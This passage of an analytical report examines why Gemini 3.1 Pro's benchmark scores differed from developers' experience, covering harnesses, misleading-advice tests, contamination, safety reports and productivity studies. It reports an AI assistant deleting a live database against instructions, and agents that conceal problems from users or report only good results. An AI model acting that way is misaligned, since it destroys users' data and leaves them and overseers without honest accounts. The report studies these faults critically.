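METR gave each model a single attempt, whereas a human developer gets comments from a reviewer and tries again, so it doesn't conclude that the models can't write acceptable code. Better instructions or a round of feedback might remove many of the faults. But someone has to write that feedback, so a model that needs more of it is more work to use.

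### The same model in a different harness

GPT-5.3-Codex scored 12.6 points higher on Terminal-Bench 2.0 in OpenAI's own harness than in Terminus-2, the harness Google used to compare all the models. GPT-5.2 gained 8.2 points from the same change. Google's comparison seems accurate. Vals AI's *Terminal-Bench 2.0* (2026) reports independent runs with Terminus-2 in which Gemini 3.1 Pro scored 67.4% and GPT-5.3-Codex 64.1%, both close to Google's figures. But most people who programmed with GPT-5.3-Codex used it in Codex, where it was better than Gemini 3.1 Pro.

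The benchmark's scores were also less precise than their decimal places suggest. In May, Terminal-Bench (2026) released version 2.1, which corrects faults in 28 of the 89 tasks. The corrections alone raised Opus 4.6's score in Claude Code by 12.1%.

The leaderboard for the corrected version, which the Terminal-Bench team ran itself, lists several models both in Terminus-2 and in their own company's harness:

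| Model | Terminus-2 | Company's own harness | Difference in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 78.2% | 83.4% (Codex) | +5.2 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 74.6% | 78.9% (Claude Code) | +4.3 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 66.1% | 69.7% (Claude Code) | +3.6 |
| Claude 5 Fable | 80.4% | 83.1% (Claude Code) | +2.7 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 70.3% | 70.7% (Gemini CLI) | +0.4 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 74.4% | 66.3% (Gemini CLI) | −8.1 |

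Each score has a margin of error of two to three points either way, so most of the single differences could be chance. Still, every model from OpenAI and Anthropic did better in its own company's harness, while Gemini 3.1 Pro gained almost nothing from Google's. Gemini 3 Pro did clearly worse there. (It also beat 3.1 Pro in Terminus-2, the reverse of what Google had found on the older version, although the margins of error overlap.)

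Gemini 3.1 Pro can score higher in a different harness. In Snorkel AI's list of the best results on Terminal-Bench 2.0, it reaches 80.2% in a harness called TongAgents, nearly 12 points above the score Google reports for it in the Terminus-2 harness. The TongAgents result is level with the best entry that used only Opus 4.7. Teams competing on a leaderboard may tune their harness to its tasks, so developers may not see the full gain on other work.

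The separate "customtools" version of Gemini 3.1 Pro dealt with a mismatch between the model and some harnesses. If the model reads and edits files through bash, a general tool that runs any command, the harness may not be able to track what the model has read or show the user an edit in the usual form. *Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview Custom Tools* (2026), a product page from OpenRouter, which resells access to models, describes the variant as preventing "overuse of a general bash tool".

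Google gave its cloud customers the variant on 23 February, four days after the main release, at the same price. It warned that quality might fluctuate on work that doesn't benefit from such tools, which is presumably why the variant didn't replace the standard version. Terminal-Bench was unlikely to expose this fault because its tasks take place on a command line, where running a command is usually the right choice.

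### Bad advice and missing details

People who write benchmarks check that the instructions are correct and complete, but users often describe a problem badly or suggest the wrong cause. Programmers call one version of this the XY problem, in which someone needs help with Y but asks about X, their own idea for solving it. For example, a driver who hears a rattle in the engine might ask how to install a louder stereo instead of asking about the rattle.

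*XYEval* (Wu, Li and colleagues at Google DeepMind, 2026) tested how AI agents handle plausible but wrong advice by adding some to each task in six existing benchmarks. For most of the benchmarks, an AI model that had seen the correct answer wrote the advice. It was phrased as a confident suggestion, such as "I think the issue is in...", rather than an order. The files, tools and grading stayed the same, so an agent could still solve the task by ignoring the suggestion.

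On Terminal-Bench, Gemini 3.1 Pro's pass rate fell from 67.4% to 36.0%, the largest relative drop in the study. Claude Opus 4.8 started at almost the same level and fell only to 61.7%. The scores without and with the bad advice were:

| Benchmark | Gemini 3.1 Pro | Claude Opus 4.8 | GPT-5.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Terminal-Bench 2.0 | 67.4 → 36.0 | 67.9 → 61.7 | 76.5 → 58.0 |
| SWE-Bench Pro | 53.8 → 37.2 | 71.0 → 59.5 | 57.5 → 48.0 |
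| SWE-Bench Verified | 77.2 → 68.8 | 90.0 → 75.5 | 80.5 → 64.0 |
| MCP Atlas | 79.6 → 58.8 | 80.0 → 75.2 | 77.8 → 61.8 |
| τ²-Bench | 88.8 → 65.8 | 89.2 → 79.2 | 89.1 → 68.8 |
| Humanity's Last Exam | 46.8 → 41.5 | 45.5 → 41.6 | 45.4 → 38.2 |

On average across the six benchmarks, Gemini 3.1 Pro lost about a quarter of its score, GPT-5.5 a fifth and Opus 4.8 a ninth. Gemini 3.7 Flash, the newer of two cheaper Gemini models in the study, matched 3.1 Pro on the original Terminal-Bench tasks but kept 53.9% with the bad advice, so Google seems to have made progress on this.

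The Terminal-Bench comparison is weakened by a difference in who wrote the bad advice. Each Gemini model received advice it had written itself, whereas Claude and GPT received advice written by Gemini 3.5 Flash. Gemini 3.1 Pro may be unusually likely to follow its own advice, or it may be better than a Flash model at inventing plausible mistakes. The two SWE-Bench tests are fairer, because Gemini 3.5 Flash wrote the advice for every model. On SWE-Bench Pro, Gemini 3.1 Pro lost 31% of its score, while Claude and GPT lost about 16% each. On SWE-Bench Verified, it lost only 11%, less than either Claude or GPT. In τ²-Bench, where the bad advice followed fixed rules written by people, Gemini lost 26%, GPT-5.5 23% and Opus 11%.

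Gemini 3.1 Pro was often easier to mislead than Opus 4.8, but the difference on Terminal-Bench may be exaggerated. Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5 are also newer than the models people compared with Gemini in February.

The agents took about as many turns with the bad advice as without it. In failed runs, they tended to accept the advice early, usually without examining it. Even when Wu and colleagues ordered agents always to follow the bad advice on SWE-Bench Verified, the agents solved between 50% and 61% of the problems, because they ran tests and corrected themselves.

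Warning the agents that users sometimes suggest the wrong solution raised Gemini 3.1 Pro's pass rate on Terminal-Bench from 36% to about 55%, but it didn't help on SWE-Bench Verified. When the warning named the exact suggestion to distrust, the model recovered nearly all of its original score on Terminal-Bench. This confirms that the wrong suggestion caused the drop, although a user who knew it was wrong wouldn't have made it.

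These results are a little surprising, since users had called the model disobedient and wilful, not gullible. Both faults could come from acting before checking, though this is only a guess. An agent that starts editing without reading the project will miss both the project's rules and the evidence that the user's diagnosis is wrong. However, every suggestion in the experiment was deliberately wrong, while developers' hunches about their own code are often right, and an agent that distrusted all advice would be tiresome too.

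Models can also do worse when correct guidance arrives in pieces. *LLMs Get Lost In Multi-Turn Conversation* (2025) split complete instructions from existing benchmarks into smaller parts, which a simulated user revealed over several messages. Models averaged 90% when they got all the information at once, but the same models averaged 65% when they got it gradually. Scores fell even with only two messages, and models that went wrong tended not to recover.

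Most people add requirements as they remember them, or when the first attempt shows that they forgot to mention one. Performance dropped when requirements were given this way in every model the researchers tested, from a small open-weight one to Gemini 2.5 Pro. The drop therefore helps explain why benchmarks overstate how well AI models in general work in practice, but it explains much less about why users were cooler about Gemini.

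A model can do well on clearly worded requests and still fail when a user leaves out one word. In an example from Google Cloud, an agent answered a database query perfectly when the request was clear, but scored zero when a vaguer request left out "TLE", the abbreviation that identified the right table. A benchmark that used only the clear wording would have recorded the task as solved.

### Small failure rates over many steps

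If an agent has a probability *p* of getting each step right, and the steps are independent, its chance of completing *n* steps without a mistake is *p*ⁿ. With 95% reliability per step, the chance of completing 20 steps is

0.95²⁰ ≈ 0.36

or 36%. With 99% reliability, it is 82%. A test of single steps would show a difference of only four points between these two agents, but one of them would finish the job more than twice as often. To finish four jobs out of five, an agent would need to get about 98.9% of its steps right.

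Real steps are not independent. An agent can notice a mistake and repair it, as the agents that ran tests did. If it repaired half of its mistakes, its effective reliability per step would rise from 95% to 97.5%, and its chance of finishing from 36% to 60%. Mistakes can also cause more mistakes. An agent that misidentifies the source of a bug may then edit the wrong file, write a test for the wrong behaviour and report that everything works.

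Some jobs are also harder for a model than others of the same length. According to METR, on tasks that take a skilled person between 90 minutes and three hours, GPT-5 succeeded every time on about a third, failed every time on another third and had mixed results on the rest. Trying again can help with tasks in the last group, but not with those the model always fails.

A benchmark that reports only an average success rate leaves all of this out. In *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) tried to measure some of it. They repeated the same tasks, reworded the instructions, made tools fail and asked agents how confident they were. They then scored the agents on consistency (whether an agent does the same thing each time), robustness (whether it copes with changes that shouldn't matter) and predictability (whether its stated confidence predicts when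 it will fail). Across 15 models, recent gains in ability had brought only small gains in reliability.

The research group's results in Princeton HAL's *Provider* show the same for Gemini. On GAIA, a set of questions for general-purpose assistants, Gemini 2.5 Pro was right 52.5% of the time and Gemini 3.1 Pro 76.2%. Overall reliability, scored from 0 to 1, rose only from 0.78 to 0.82. When the researchers reworded requests without changing their meaning, 3.1 Pro's accuracy fell by 14% on GAIA and by 16% in a test of airline customer service. Its costs and running times on GAIA also typically varied by about 30% of their average between runs of the same task.

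Users would notice this kind of unreliability, but it doesn't distinguish Gemini from its rivals. Rabanser and colleagues found that the leading companies' models clustered closely together. Gemini also did well in METR's long tasks and on Terminal-Bench, where a model has to get many steps right. It should have done worse if its errors were compounding much faster than those of its rivals.

### Restraint, obedience and clear reporting

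Two models that fix the same bug get the same marks on SWE-Bench Verified, even if one of them also reorganises three functions nearby.

Some benchmarks test whether models follow instructions, including IFBench and τ²-Bench, in which an agent has to obey a company's rules. But a model can follow an instruction about how to format an answer and still ignore one about which files to leave alone.

In the airline test, Princeton HAL also checked whether agents broke rules, such as a ban on unauthorised actions. Gemini 3.1 Pro followed the rules in 94% of tasks, compared with 88% for Gemini 2.5 Pro and 97% for the cheaper Gemini 3.5 Flash. This suggests that Google's models had become more restrained. Whether the remaining 6% matters depends on what the agent can access. Rabanser and colleagues recall that Replit's coding assistant deleted a customer's live database despite instructions forbidding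 it. An average success rate would count that as one failed task, the same as a badly formatted reply.

Clear reporting gets even less attention. On τ²-Bench, Wu and colleagues compared agents' hidden reasoning with their messages to the simulated customer. The three Gemini models' reasoning identified a problem with the request in an average of 92% of conversations. In 23% of those cases, Gemini 3.1 Pro never mentioned the problem to the customer, compared with 34% and 31% for the two Flash models. Gemini 3.1 Pro's rate fell when a stubborn customer demanded an explanation, and fell further, to under 8%, when it was instructed to expect such a customer.

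The study published no such figures for Claude or GPT, so it can't show whether Gemini was worse. Other companies' agents may well have the same fault. *Are Your Agents Upward Deceivers?* (2025) describes experiments in which AI agents behaved towards their users like employees who hide bad news from a manager or report only the good results.

These habits are hard to score because people want different things, as the mixed reactions to Gemini's unrequested help showed. A grader has to know what the user would have wanted before marking an unrequested change as a fault. METR's maintainers could judge that for their own projects, but they had to read every change, and METR paid them by the hour. An automatic test costs almost nothing to repeat, so benchmark makers have good reason to prefer tasks that a test can check.

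### Uneven results in the safety tests

Google also tested Gemini 3.1 Pro for dangerous abilities, with equally uneven results. The company's safety framework sets critical capability levels. Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3 Pro Frontier Safety Framework Report* (2025) defines these as levels at which a model may pose a heightened risk of severe harm unless the company takes precautions. Each level has an alert threshold set below it, which leaves a margin for any progress before the next round of tests.

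According to Google DeepMind's model card, Gemini 3.1 Pro reached the alert threshold for cyberattacks, as earlier Gemini models had. It stayed below the thresholds for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, harmful manipulation, machine learning research and misalignment, and reached no critical level.

The model succeeded almost 100% of the time on three situational-awareness challenges, which test what it understands about its own situation. Google said it still did not reach the misalignment threshold because its results on the other challenges were inconsistent. The model's average score on RE-Bench improved but was also below the threshold for machine learning research.

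The model's inconsistency therefore counted in its favour here, although it frustrates users. That is reasonable if serious harm would require many correct steps in a row, but less so if someone can keep trying until one attempt succeeds.

Mowshowitz was glad that Google had run the tests but called the reporting "rather unacceptable" and a very poor precedent, because a model that might be the best in the world had received only a quick summary. (He wrote that it had reached several alert thresholds, but the card lists only the one for cyberattacks.)

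The comparison with Gemini 3 Pro supports his complaint. Google reported that Gemini 3 Pro solved 11 of 12 hard cybersecurity challenges in an older set and none of 13 in a newer one, along with three of 11 situational-awareness challenges and one of four stealth challenges. It also summarised outside testers' findings. For 3.1 Pro, Google wrote in the model card only that cyber capabilities had increased, and gave neither a cyber score nor the number of situational-awareness challenges solved. On its *Frontier Safety* page, Google DeepMind promises full results in safety reports and summaries in model cards. But for more detail on 3.1 Pro, the card refers readers to the Gemini 3 Pro report, which Google published three months before 3.1 Pro came out.

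A week earlier, Google had already drawn criticism for releasing an upgrade to Deep Think without any safety results. Nathan Calvin, of the AI policy group Encode, asked whether he had missed them, and wrote that it "seems nuts" not to publish any after such a jump in capability. He argued that companies have a bad incentive if those that disclose risks are criticised and those that disclose nothing are not. After correcting its first statement, Google said that the upgrade didn't trigger the framework's requirements, but that it had done extra testing and would share the results soon. Mowshowitz welcomed the testing but disputed that it was optional and objected to the delay. The card for 3.1 Pro did cover Deep Think, and Google used that mode for most of the tests in it.

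Noam Brown, a researcher at OpenAI, argued that the critics had overlooked how much a model's capability depends on the computation it may spend on a question. He said anyone willing to build a system around an existing model and pay for more computation could already go far beyond Deep Think. Most companies had written their safety frameworks in about 2023, before this mattered much. Brown proposed that testers state a budget, for example by asking what a model can do with $1,000 of computation and a really good harness. ARC-AGI already works this way, publishing the cost of each puzzle next to the score.

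When Brown wrote, people still believed that Deep Think ran on Gemini 3 Pro. It ran on a new model, so extra computation didn't fully explain its better scores, but his general argument doesn't depend on that case. Mowshowitz's answer would apply even if Deep Think had run on Gemini 3 Pro. If outsiders could easily have built something as good as Deep Think, he wrote, Google should have tested Gemini 3 Pro with a system of that kind before releasing it. If they couldn't, Deep Think needed its own tests. He added that working out how to spend $1,000 usefully on one question is a large part of the cost, so a company that offers this as a finished product gives malicious users a real advantage.

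Google's own results give Brown's argument mixed support. On ARC-AGI-2, Deep Think scored 7.5 points higher than the ordinary model, at about 14 times the price per puzzle. In the cybersecurity tests, Deep Think showed no more ability than the ordinary model even with a lot of computation, and did considerably worse once Google DeepMind accounted for cost.

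## Were the scores raised by training for the tests?

Many people have a simpler explanation for scores that don't match their experience. They say companies train their models for the tests. This charge can mean three things, and each would leave different evidence.

Contamination means a benchmark's questions, or close copies of them, are in a model's training data. The model can then answer from memory, so testers check whether it can recite a question or the official answer after seeing only a fragment. They can also compare its scores on published questions and on new ones of the same difficulty.

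A company can also train a model on thousands of tasks that resemble a benchmark without using any of its questions. The model gets better at that kind of task without memorizing the answers. Testers can detect this by changing the test's format. If the score then drops sharply, or if it had risen much faster than the model's scores on other tests, the skill is probably narrow.

Finally, a company can run many benchmarks and publish only its good results. Each published score is accurate, but the selection makes the model look better than it is. Outsiders can discover this by running the benchmarks the company left out.

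### The hidden puzzles of ARC-AGI-2

The suspicion of training for the test is strongest for ARC-AGI-2, Google's headline result. The AI researcher François Chollet designed the first version of the test in 2019 to measure how efficiently a system learns something new. The puzzles use grids of up to 30 by 30 cells in ten colours. Each puzzle has its own rule, so memorising the answers to old puzzles doesn't help with new ones.

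*ARC-AGI-3* (2026), a paper by the ARC Prize Foundation, reports that people need about 30 seconds on average for a puzzle from the first version of the test and about 300 for one from ARC-AGI-2, whose puzzles often combine several rules. The foundation kept only puzzles that at least two untrained people had solved, according to *ARC Prize 2025* (2026). *The ARC of Progress towards AGI* (2026), a survey of research on the test, still puts people's average accuracy at 60%, lower than Gemini 3.1 Pro's 77.1%.

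The foundation publishes some puzzles for developers to train on, keeps a fully private set for its own competition, and tests commercial models on a semi-private set. It doesn't publish the semi-private set, so Gemini 3.1 Pro can't have got its score by memorising published answers. But the foundation has to send those puzzles to the companies' servers, because the models run only there, and a company could in theory keep a copy. The foundation itself suspects training on similar puzzles.

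### Signs of ARC data in Gemini's reasoning

In late 2025, ARC Prize (2025) reported that an earlier version of Google's Deep Think mode had used ARC's colour code in testing without being given it. Models receive the puzzles as rows of digits, each standing for a colour, and the foundation's prompt doesn't mention ARC or explain the colours. Yet Gemini's reasoning included "Target is Green (3). Pattern is Magenta (6) Solid", which matches the code. The foundation concluded that ARC data was "well represented" in the model.

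That alone is weak evidence of anything improper. The public puzzles are there for companies to use, and a model trained on a large part of the web could pick up the colour code from discussions of them. But the foundation suspects that companies have also trained their models on huge numbers of similar puzzles. *ARC-AGI-3* describes how this could work. A model generates new puzzles and attempts them, a program checks the answers, and the company trains the model on the reasoning that led to correct ones. After millions of such puzzles, a hidden one will usually resemble something in the model's training. The foundation believes this has happened with both early versions of the test, "either incidentally or intentionally", but in 2025 it couldn't say how much this training had raised the scores.

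The colour evidence predates Gemini 3.1 Pro, and Gemini 3 Pro scored only 31.1%, so knowing the colours was not enough for a high score. Google may have added a lot of practice between November and February, but it hasn't published enough about the training to show whether it did.

Other companies' scores were rising quickly too. Claude Opus 4.5 scored 37.6% in late 2025, and Opus 4.6 scored 68.8% in February. *PotARCin* (Beger, Yi and Mitchell, 2026) cites reports that Opus 4.6 and OpenAI's older o3 had trained on public puzzles from the first version of the test, and says other leading models probably had similar exposure. If practice inflated Gemini's score, it probably inflated its rivals' scores too.

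Training on imitations of a benchmark's puzzles doesn't always lead to a high score on the benchmark. In *Rules, Traces and Routing Statistics* (2026), training an open model on 36,000 computer-generated puzzles raised its accuracy on new puzzles from the same generator from 5.8% to 61.7%, but it scored only 26.5% on the benchmark itself. A large company can afford better imitations and starts with a stronger model, but its puzzles still have to be similar enough to the hidden ones for the training to carry over.

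Some of the gain may not have required practice on puzzles. The company Poetiq raised Gemini 3 Pro's score from 31% to 54% without retraining it, using software that made the model check and revise its answers at a cost of about $31 a puzzle. Gemini 3 Pro evidently had some of the necessary ability but used it unreliably. General training in checking its own work could have made Gemini 3.1 Pro better at these puzzles and at other tasks.

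### New puzzles and a new format

Beger and colleagues tested Gemini 3.1 Pro on 400 published puzzles from the first version of ARC and 50 new ones they made by hand. At low reasoning effort, the model solved 89.1% of the published puzzles but only 45.0% of the new ones. Contamination could cause a drop like this, but the researchers also judged the new puzzles to be harder, and the other four models they tested did worse on them too. These figures aren't comparable with Google's headline score, because official ARC scores count a puzzle as solved if either of two answers is right, and Google used the model's high reasoning setting.

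The researchers also asked each model to use the rule of a puzzle in five other ways, such as writing a program that applies it or repairing an example that breaks it. On the published puzzles, Gemini succeeded at all five for 58% of the puzzles and Opus 4.6 for 38%. On the new puzzles, no model managed more than 8%, and Opus had the best score on five of the study's six individual measures. Gemini's advantage disappeared on the new puzzles, as would happen if it had practised more than Opus. But Opus used many more tokens on the new puzzles, so it may have done better by reasoning for longer.

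In March 2026, the ARC Prize Foundation changed the format altogether. ARC-AGI-3 consists of small turn-based games on a grid of 64 by 64 cells. The player can press a few keys or click on a cell, and has to find out from the results how the game works and even what the goal is. The score depends on how many actions the player takes compared with a person. If a person finishes a level in 10 actions and a model takes 100, the model gets

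(10 / 100)² = 0.01

or 1% for that level. To make practice less useful, the foundation published only 25 of the 135 games and designed the hidden ones to be deliberately different.

The Decoder reported that Gemini 3.1 Pro scored 0.37% at launch, the highest of the four scores it listed, ahead of GPT-5.4 with 0.26% and Opus 4.6 with 0.25%. An April version of the foundation's paper gives Gemini 0.40% and Opus 0.50%. These scores are too close to zero for their order to be meaningful.

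A fall from 77.1% to less than 1% is what one would expect if practice with the old format had produced the high scores. But the games also require exploration and planning, which the puzzles never tested, so a model could have real skill at the puzzles and still do very badly at the games. Opus 4.6's score fell nearly as much.

The harness also had a large effect. One that researchers built by hand raised Opus 4.6's score from 0% to 97.1% on a variant of one game but left it at 0% on another. Later in the year, ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reported that the model scored 62.7% in the foundation's standard harness, where a model keeps only the notes it writes, and 99.9% in a harness that also preserved its hidden reasoning between turns. Gemini's low score in the spring may therefore reflect the test conditions as well as the model.

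Models from companies other than Google also relied too much on familiar examples. ARC Prize's *Analyzing GPT-5.5 & Opus 4.7 with ARC-AGI-3* describes how those two models repeatedly mistook unfamiliar games for ones in their training data, including Tetris, Frogger and Sokoban.

### A forecast that changed overnight

One forecaster had been using other benchmarks to predict the time horizons that METR would eventually measure. The forecaster used item response theory, a method from school testing that estimates the ability of the test-takers and the difficulty of the tests together. In a common form, a model's expected score is

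1 / (1 + e^(−*a*(*θ* − *b*)))

where *θ* is the model's ability, *b* is the difficulty of the test and *a* is how sharply the test separates strong models from weak ones. All three have to be inferred from the scores. If a model does unexpectedly well on one test, the method can conclude that the model is more able, that the test is easier, or a bit of both.

Before Gemini 3.1 Pro came out, ARC-AGI-2 was the hardest test in the forecaster's set by this measure. Opus 4.6's high score on it led to a time horizon estimate that the forecaster found implausibly long. When the forecaster added Gemini's scores on 20 February, the day after the release, ARC-AGI-2 looked easier relative to the other tests and SWE-Bench Pro looked harder. Gemini's estimated time horizon was 11 hours at a 50% success rate, well above the estimates for Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.3-Codex. The forecaster expected the true figure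 to be lower, because Gemini 3 Pro had fallen 18.5% short of its estimate. The same shortfall would reduce 11 hours to about nine.

Google's results table shows how unusual the ARC-AGI-2 gain was. The odds of success, meaning the percentage solved divided by the percentage not solved, make gains at different levels easier to compare. Between Gemini 3 Pro and Gemini 3.1 Pro, they changed as follows:

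| Benchmark | Gemini 3 Pro | Gemini 3.1 Pro | Increase in odds |
|---|---|---|---|
| ARC-AGI-2 | 31.1% | 77.1% | 7.5 times |
| BrowseComp | 59.2% | 85.9% | 4.2 times |
| APEX-Agents | 18.4% | 33.5% | 2.2 times |
| Terminal-Bench 2.0 | 56.9% | 68.5% | 1.6 times |
| SWE-Bench Verified | 76.2% | 80.6% | 1.3 times |

Training aimed at ARC-AGI-2 would produce this pattern, but so would a real improvement in abstract reasoning that helps less with other work. The forecaster also had few scores for the newest models, so a single extreme result could change the estimates a lot. The new fit is good evidence that the ARC-AGI-2 score overstated Gemini's general improvement, but it can't show why.

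### Gains that are harder to explain away

The 18% on CritPt is the best evidence that Gemini 3.1 Pro had become better at hard reasoning. The physics problems are unpublished, and Artificial Analysis ran the test itself, with access Google gave it before the release. Google may well have trained the model on other difficult physics problems, but a model that solves new ones at twice the rate of its predecessor has learned some physics, which is what the test is supposed to measure.

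Gemini's first place on Mercor's APEX-Agents supports the same conclusion for professional work, since practice with coloured grids is unlikely to explain it.

There is also little sign that Google hid bad results, since its results table includes the tests on which Gemini trailed. The forecaster trusted Google's figures more than the other companies' for this reason, and suspected that Anthropic left out SWE-Bench Pro because Opus 4.6 did badly on it. Google's launch post quoted only ARC-AGI-2 and gave a much more favorable impression than the table.

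Independent results were somewhat less favorable to Gemini. On SWE-Bench Verified, Epoch AI measured 76% for Gemini and 79% for Opus 4.6, while Google reported 80.6% and 80.8%. Different harnesses could account for these gaps. On MirrorCode, another software engineering benchmark, Epoch AI gives Gemini 9% and Opus 33%. Google's table doesn't include MirrorCode, but Epoch AI may have run it after the launch, so its absence isn't evidence of concealment.

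### A worn-out coding benchmark

Four days after Google released Gemini 3.1 Pro, OpenAI stopped reporting scores on SWE-Bench Verified, a benchmark it had helped to create. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) gives faulty tests and contamination as the reasons.

OpenAI had at least six engineers review each of 138 problems that its o3 model had not solved consistently in 64 attempts. They found serious faults in 59.4% of the problems, or about 82. Some of the tests rejected correct solutions. One required a function called `get_annotation`, which the problem description never mentioned. Other tests checked for features that nobody had asked for. Those 82 problems make up 16.4% of the benchmark, so a model that solved everything else would score 83.6%. The leading models already scored about 81%, which left very little room to tell them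 apart.

A model can pass a faulty test if it has memorized the original solution. To check for this, OpenAI had GPT-5 prompt three models for up to 15 turns per problem, varying its approach to draw out memorized material. All three could reproduce parts of some problems or their solutions. Given the ID of a problem about usernames, Gemini 3 Flash gave details of the task and the exact correction, including line numbers. Claude Opus 4.5 reproduced a programmer's comment word for word, and GPT-5.2 reproduced the fix for another problem.

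OpenAI didn't test Gemini 3.1 Pro, though the model probably had similar exposure to these public projects. Contamination across all three companies' models doesn't explain why Gemini would score higher than its rivals, and Gemini didn't score higher on this benchmark.

The Decoder suggested that OpenAI might have a strategic motive, because a contaminated benchmark can make competitors look better. OpenAI's own models were indeed ahead of Gemini on SWE-Bench Pro, the replacement it recommended. OpenAI's later *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* estimates that about 30% of the tasks in SWE-Bench Pro are broken and withdraws that recommendation. Some tasks have tests that are too strict, while others have tests that an incomplete solution can pass. With that many faulty tasks, the 1.4-point gap between GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3.1 Pro is not a reliable guide to which was better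 at coding.

### How much of the gap this can explain

Training for ARC-AGI-2 could explain why people expected too much. Google said the model had more than doubled its predecessor's reasoning performance, but some users noticed hardly any difference. On Epoch AI's index, Gemini 3.1 Pro scores 156, only three points above Gemini 3 Pro.

An inflated ARC-AGI-2 score wouldn't explain why the model led the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index, because ARC-AGI-2 isn't one of the index's ten tests. Contamination may have raised some of the other scores, particularly on exams with published questions, but it would account for the lead only if it were worse in Gemini than in its rivals, and none of the evidence above shows that.

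The complaints also suggest a different explanation. If practice had produced the high scores without much real ability, users should have found the model stupid. But many of those who disliked working with it called it very smart, and objected to its botched edits, poor use of tools and unrequested changes, which would have annoyed them whatever it scored on ARC-AGI-2.

A broader version of the explanation is more convincing. *ARC-AGI-3* argues that reasoning models improve most in fields where a program can check answers exactly. Companies can therefore make rapid progress on puzzles and programming contests without trying to cheat on any benchmark, while habits that are hard to score, such as restraint and clear reporting, may improve more slowly. But Anthropic and OpenAI faced the same difficulty, so this doesn't explain why developers found their models easier to work with.

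## Can user experience be measured better than by anecdote?

Most of the evidence that developers preferred working with Anthropic's and OpenAI's models comes from people who chose to post about it, and annoyed users may post more often than satisfied ones. Suppose 900 of a model's 1,000 users are satisfied and 100 are annoyed, and 2% of the satisfied users and 30% of the annoyed ones post. Readers will find 18 favourable posts and 30 unfavourable ones. Liu and colleagues object similarly to research based on bug reports and developers' help forums, which mostly capture failures.

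People who tried Gemini 3.1 Pro for an evening were often comparing it with a model they had used for months. They also knew which model they were using, so a bug could confirm a low opinion of Google, while they might dismiss the same bug in Claude as bad luck. What they had already experienced or read also influenced what they looked for. Someone whose files Gemini 3 Pro had edited without permission would watch for that, and someone who had read about the doubled ARC-AGI-2 score would expect a large improvement.

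These biases matter less for reports of specific faults, such as a model printing "Done" over and over, than for a general impression that one model speeds up work.

### Developers who wrongly thought AI had saved them time

Becker, Rush and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity*, compared such impressions with working times. The researchers, who work at METR, recruited 16 programmers with an average of five years' experience on the open-source projects in the study. The programmers supplied 246 real tasks, and a simulated coin toss decided for nearly all of them whether AI was allowed. When it was, they mostly used the code editor Cursor with Claude 3.5 or 3.7 Sonnet. The researchers defined the effect of AI as

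(average time with AI allowed / average time with AI forbidden) − 1

so a negative result means that AI saved time. The programmers predicted −24% beforehand and estimated −20% afterwards, but the measured effect was +19%. In other words, a job that would have taken 100 minutes without AI took about 119 minutes with it, and the programmers believed it had taken 80. Experts in economics and machine learning had predicted savings of 39% and 38%.

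The slowdown may not apply widely. These programmers knew their projects very well, the projects had strict standards, and fewer than half of the participants had used Cursor before. The trial also compared working with AI to working without it, rather than comparing models. If people overrate every model by the same amount, they can still tell which of two is better. But after about 15 tasks each, these programmers thought AI had saved them time when it had slowed them substantially, so an impression formed in one evening that Opus is a little faster than Gemini deserves little trust.

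AI tools have improved a lot since then. METR (2026) began a second trial in August 2025, with 57 developers and more than 800 tasks. The ten developers who had also taken part in the first trial needed 18% less time with AI (confidence interval 38% less to 9% more), and the 47 new ones needed 4% less (15% less to 9% more). Both intervals include zero.

METR considers these results unreliable, mainly because many developers no longer wanted to do half of their work without AI, so the trial missed some of AI's keenest users. Between 30% and 50% of the participants held back some tasks to avoid doing them without AI. One avoided submitting any task that would take 20 hours by hand if AI could finish it in two. METR had also cut the pay from $150 to $50 an hour, and people who worked on something else while an agent was running found it hard to report their time. METR thinks AI probably saved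 developers more time in early 2026 than a year earlier, but has only very weak evidence of how much.

Surveys are cheaper and can reach more people. Between February and April 2026, METR (2026) asked 349 technical workers how AI had changed their work. The median answers were that AI made them three times as fast but only 1.4 to 2 times as valuable to their team, depending on the wording of the question. Both can be true if, for example, a researcher uses AI to build an interactive dashboard in an hour instead of a week, but the project had little need for one.

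METR doubts that the gains were this large. Only about 2% of the people it emailed responded, and its own staff, who knew about the earlier trial, gave the lowest estimates of any group. Seven respondents reported at least a tenfold gain in value on two or more questions. METR could inspect public work by two of them, and was confident that both had overstated their gains.

### How Arena turns votes into ratings

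According to Arena's *FAQ*, a vote counts only if the visitor casts it before the site reveals the models' names. Arena then analyses all the votes together with the Bradley-Terry method, which gives each model a strength *β*. The probability that a voter prefers model A to model B is

*β*(A) / (*β*(A) + *β*(B))

If model A is three times as strong as model B, it should win 75% of their contests, which corresponds to a gap of about 191 points on the usual rating scale. A program estimates the strengths by finding the values that make the recorded votes most probable. Beating a strong model therefore counts for more than beating a weak one. The method can also rank two models that have never been compared directly, as long as a chain of contests with other models links them.

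The method assumes that if model A usually beats B and B usually beats C, A will usually beat C. It also averages over people who want different things. *Personalized Benchmarking* (Gârbacea, Wang and Tan, 2026) calculated separate rankings for 115 frequent voters from a 2023 Arena dataset. The average correlation between a voter's own ranking and the overall one was only 0.04 with the Bradley-Terry method and 0.43 with the older Elo method. Some of these voters had cast only 25 votes across 20 models, so much of the disagreement may be noise. Still, a model's overall rank can easily differ from where a particular person would place it.

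Hiding the models' names doesn't remove every influence of habit. In March 2026, Arena began turning some ordinary conversations with a single model into blind contests. It found that voters in these contests favoured the answer on the left and models from the company whose model had written the earlier replies. Voters may have got used to that company's style, or a company's models may be better at continuing each other's conversations. Arena now corrects for both effects.

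### Private testing and Llama 4

In April 2025, Meta entered a version of its Llama 4 Maverick model on Arena that differed from the one people could download. In a statement reproduced by Willison (2025), Arena wrote that Meta should have made it clearer that this version was "a customized model to optimize for human preference". Arena published more than 2,000 of its contests, added the downloadable version to the ranking and changed its rules. Surge AI, which sells evaluation data and so has an interest in criticising Arena, reports that the customised version, when asked the time, replied with bullet points, bold text and emojis but no direct answer.

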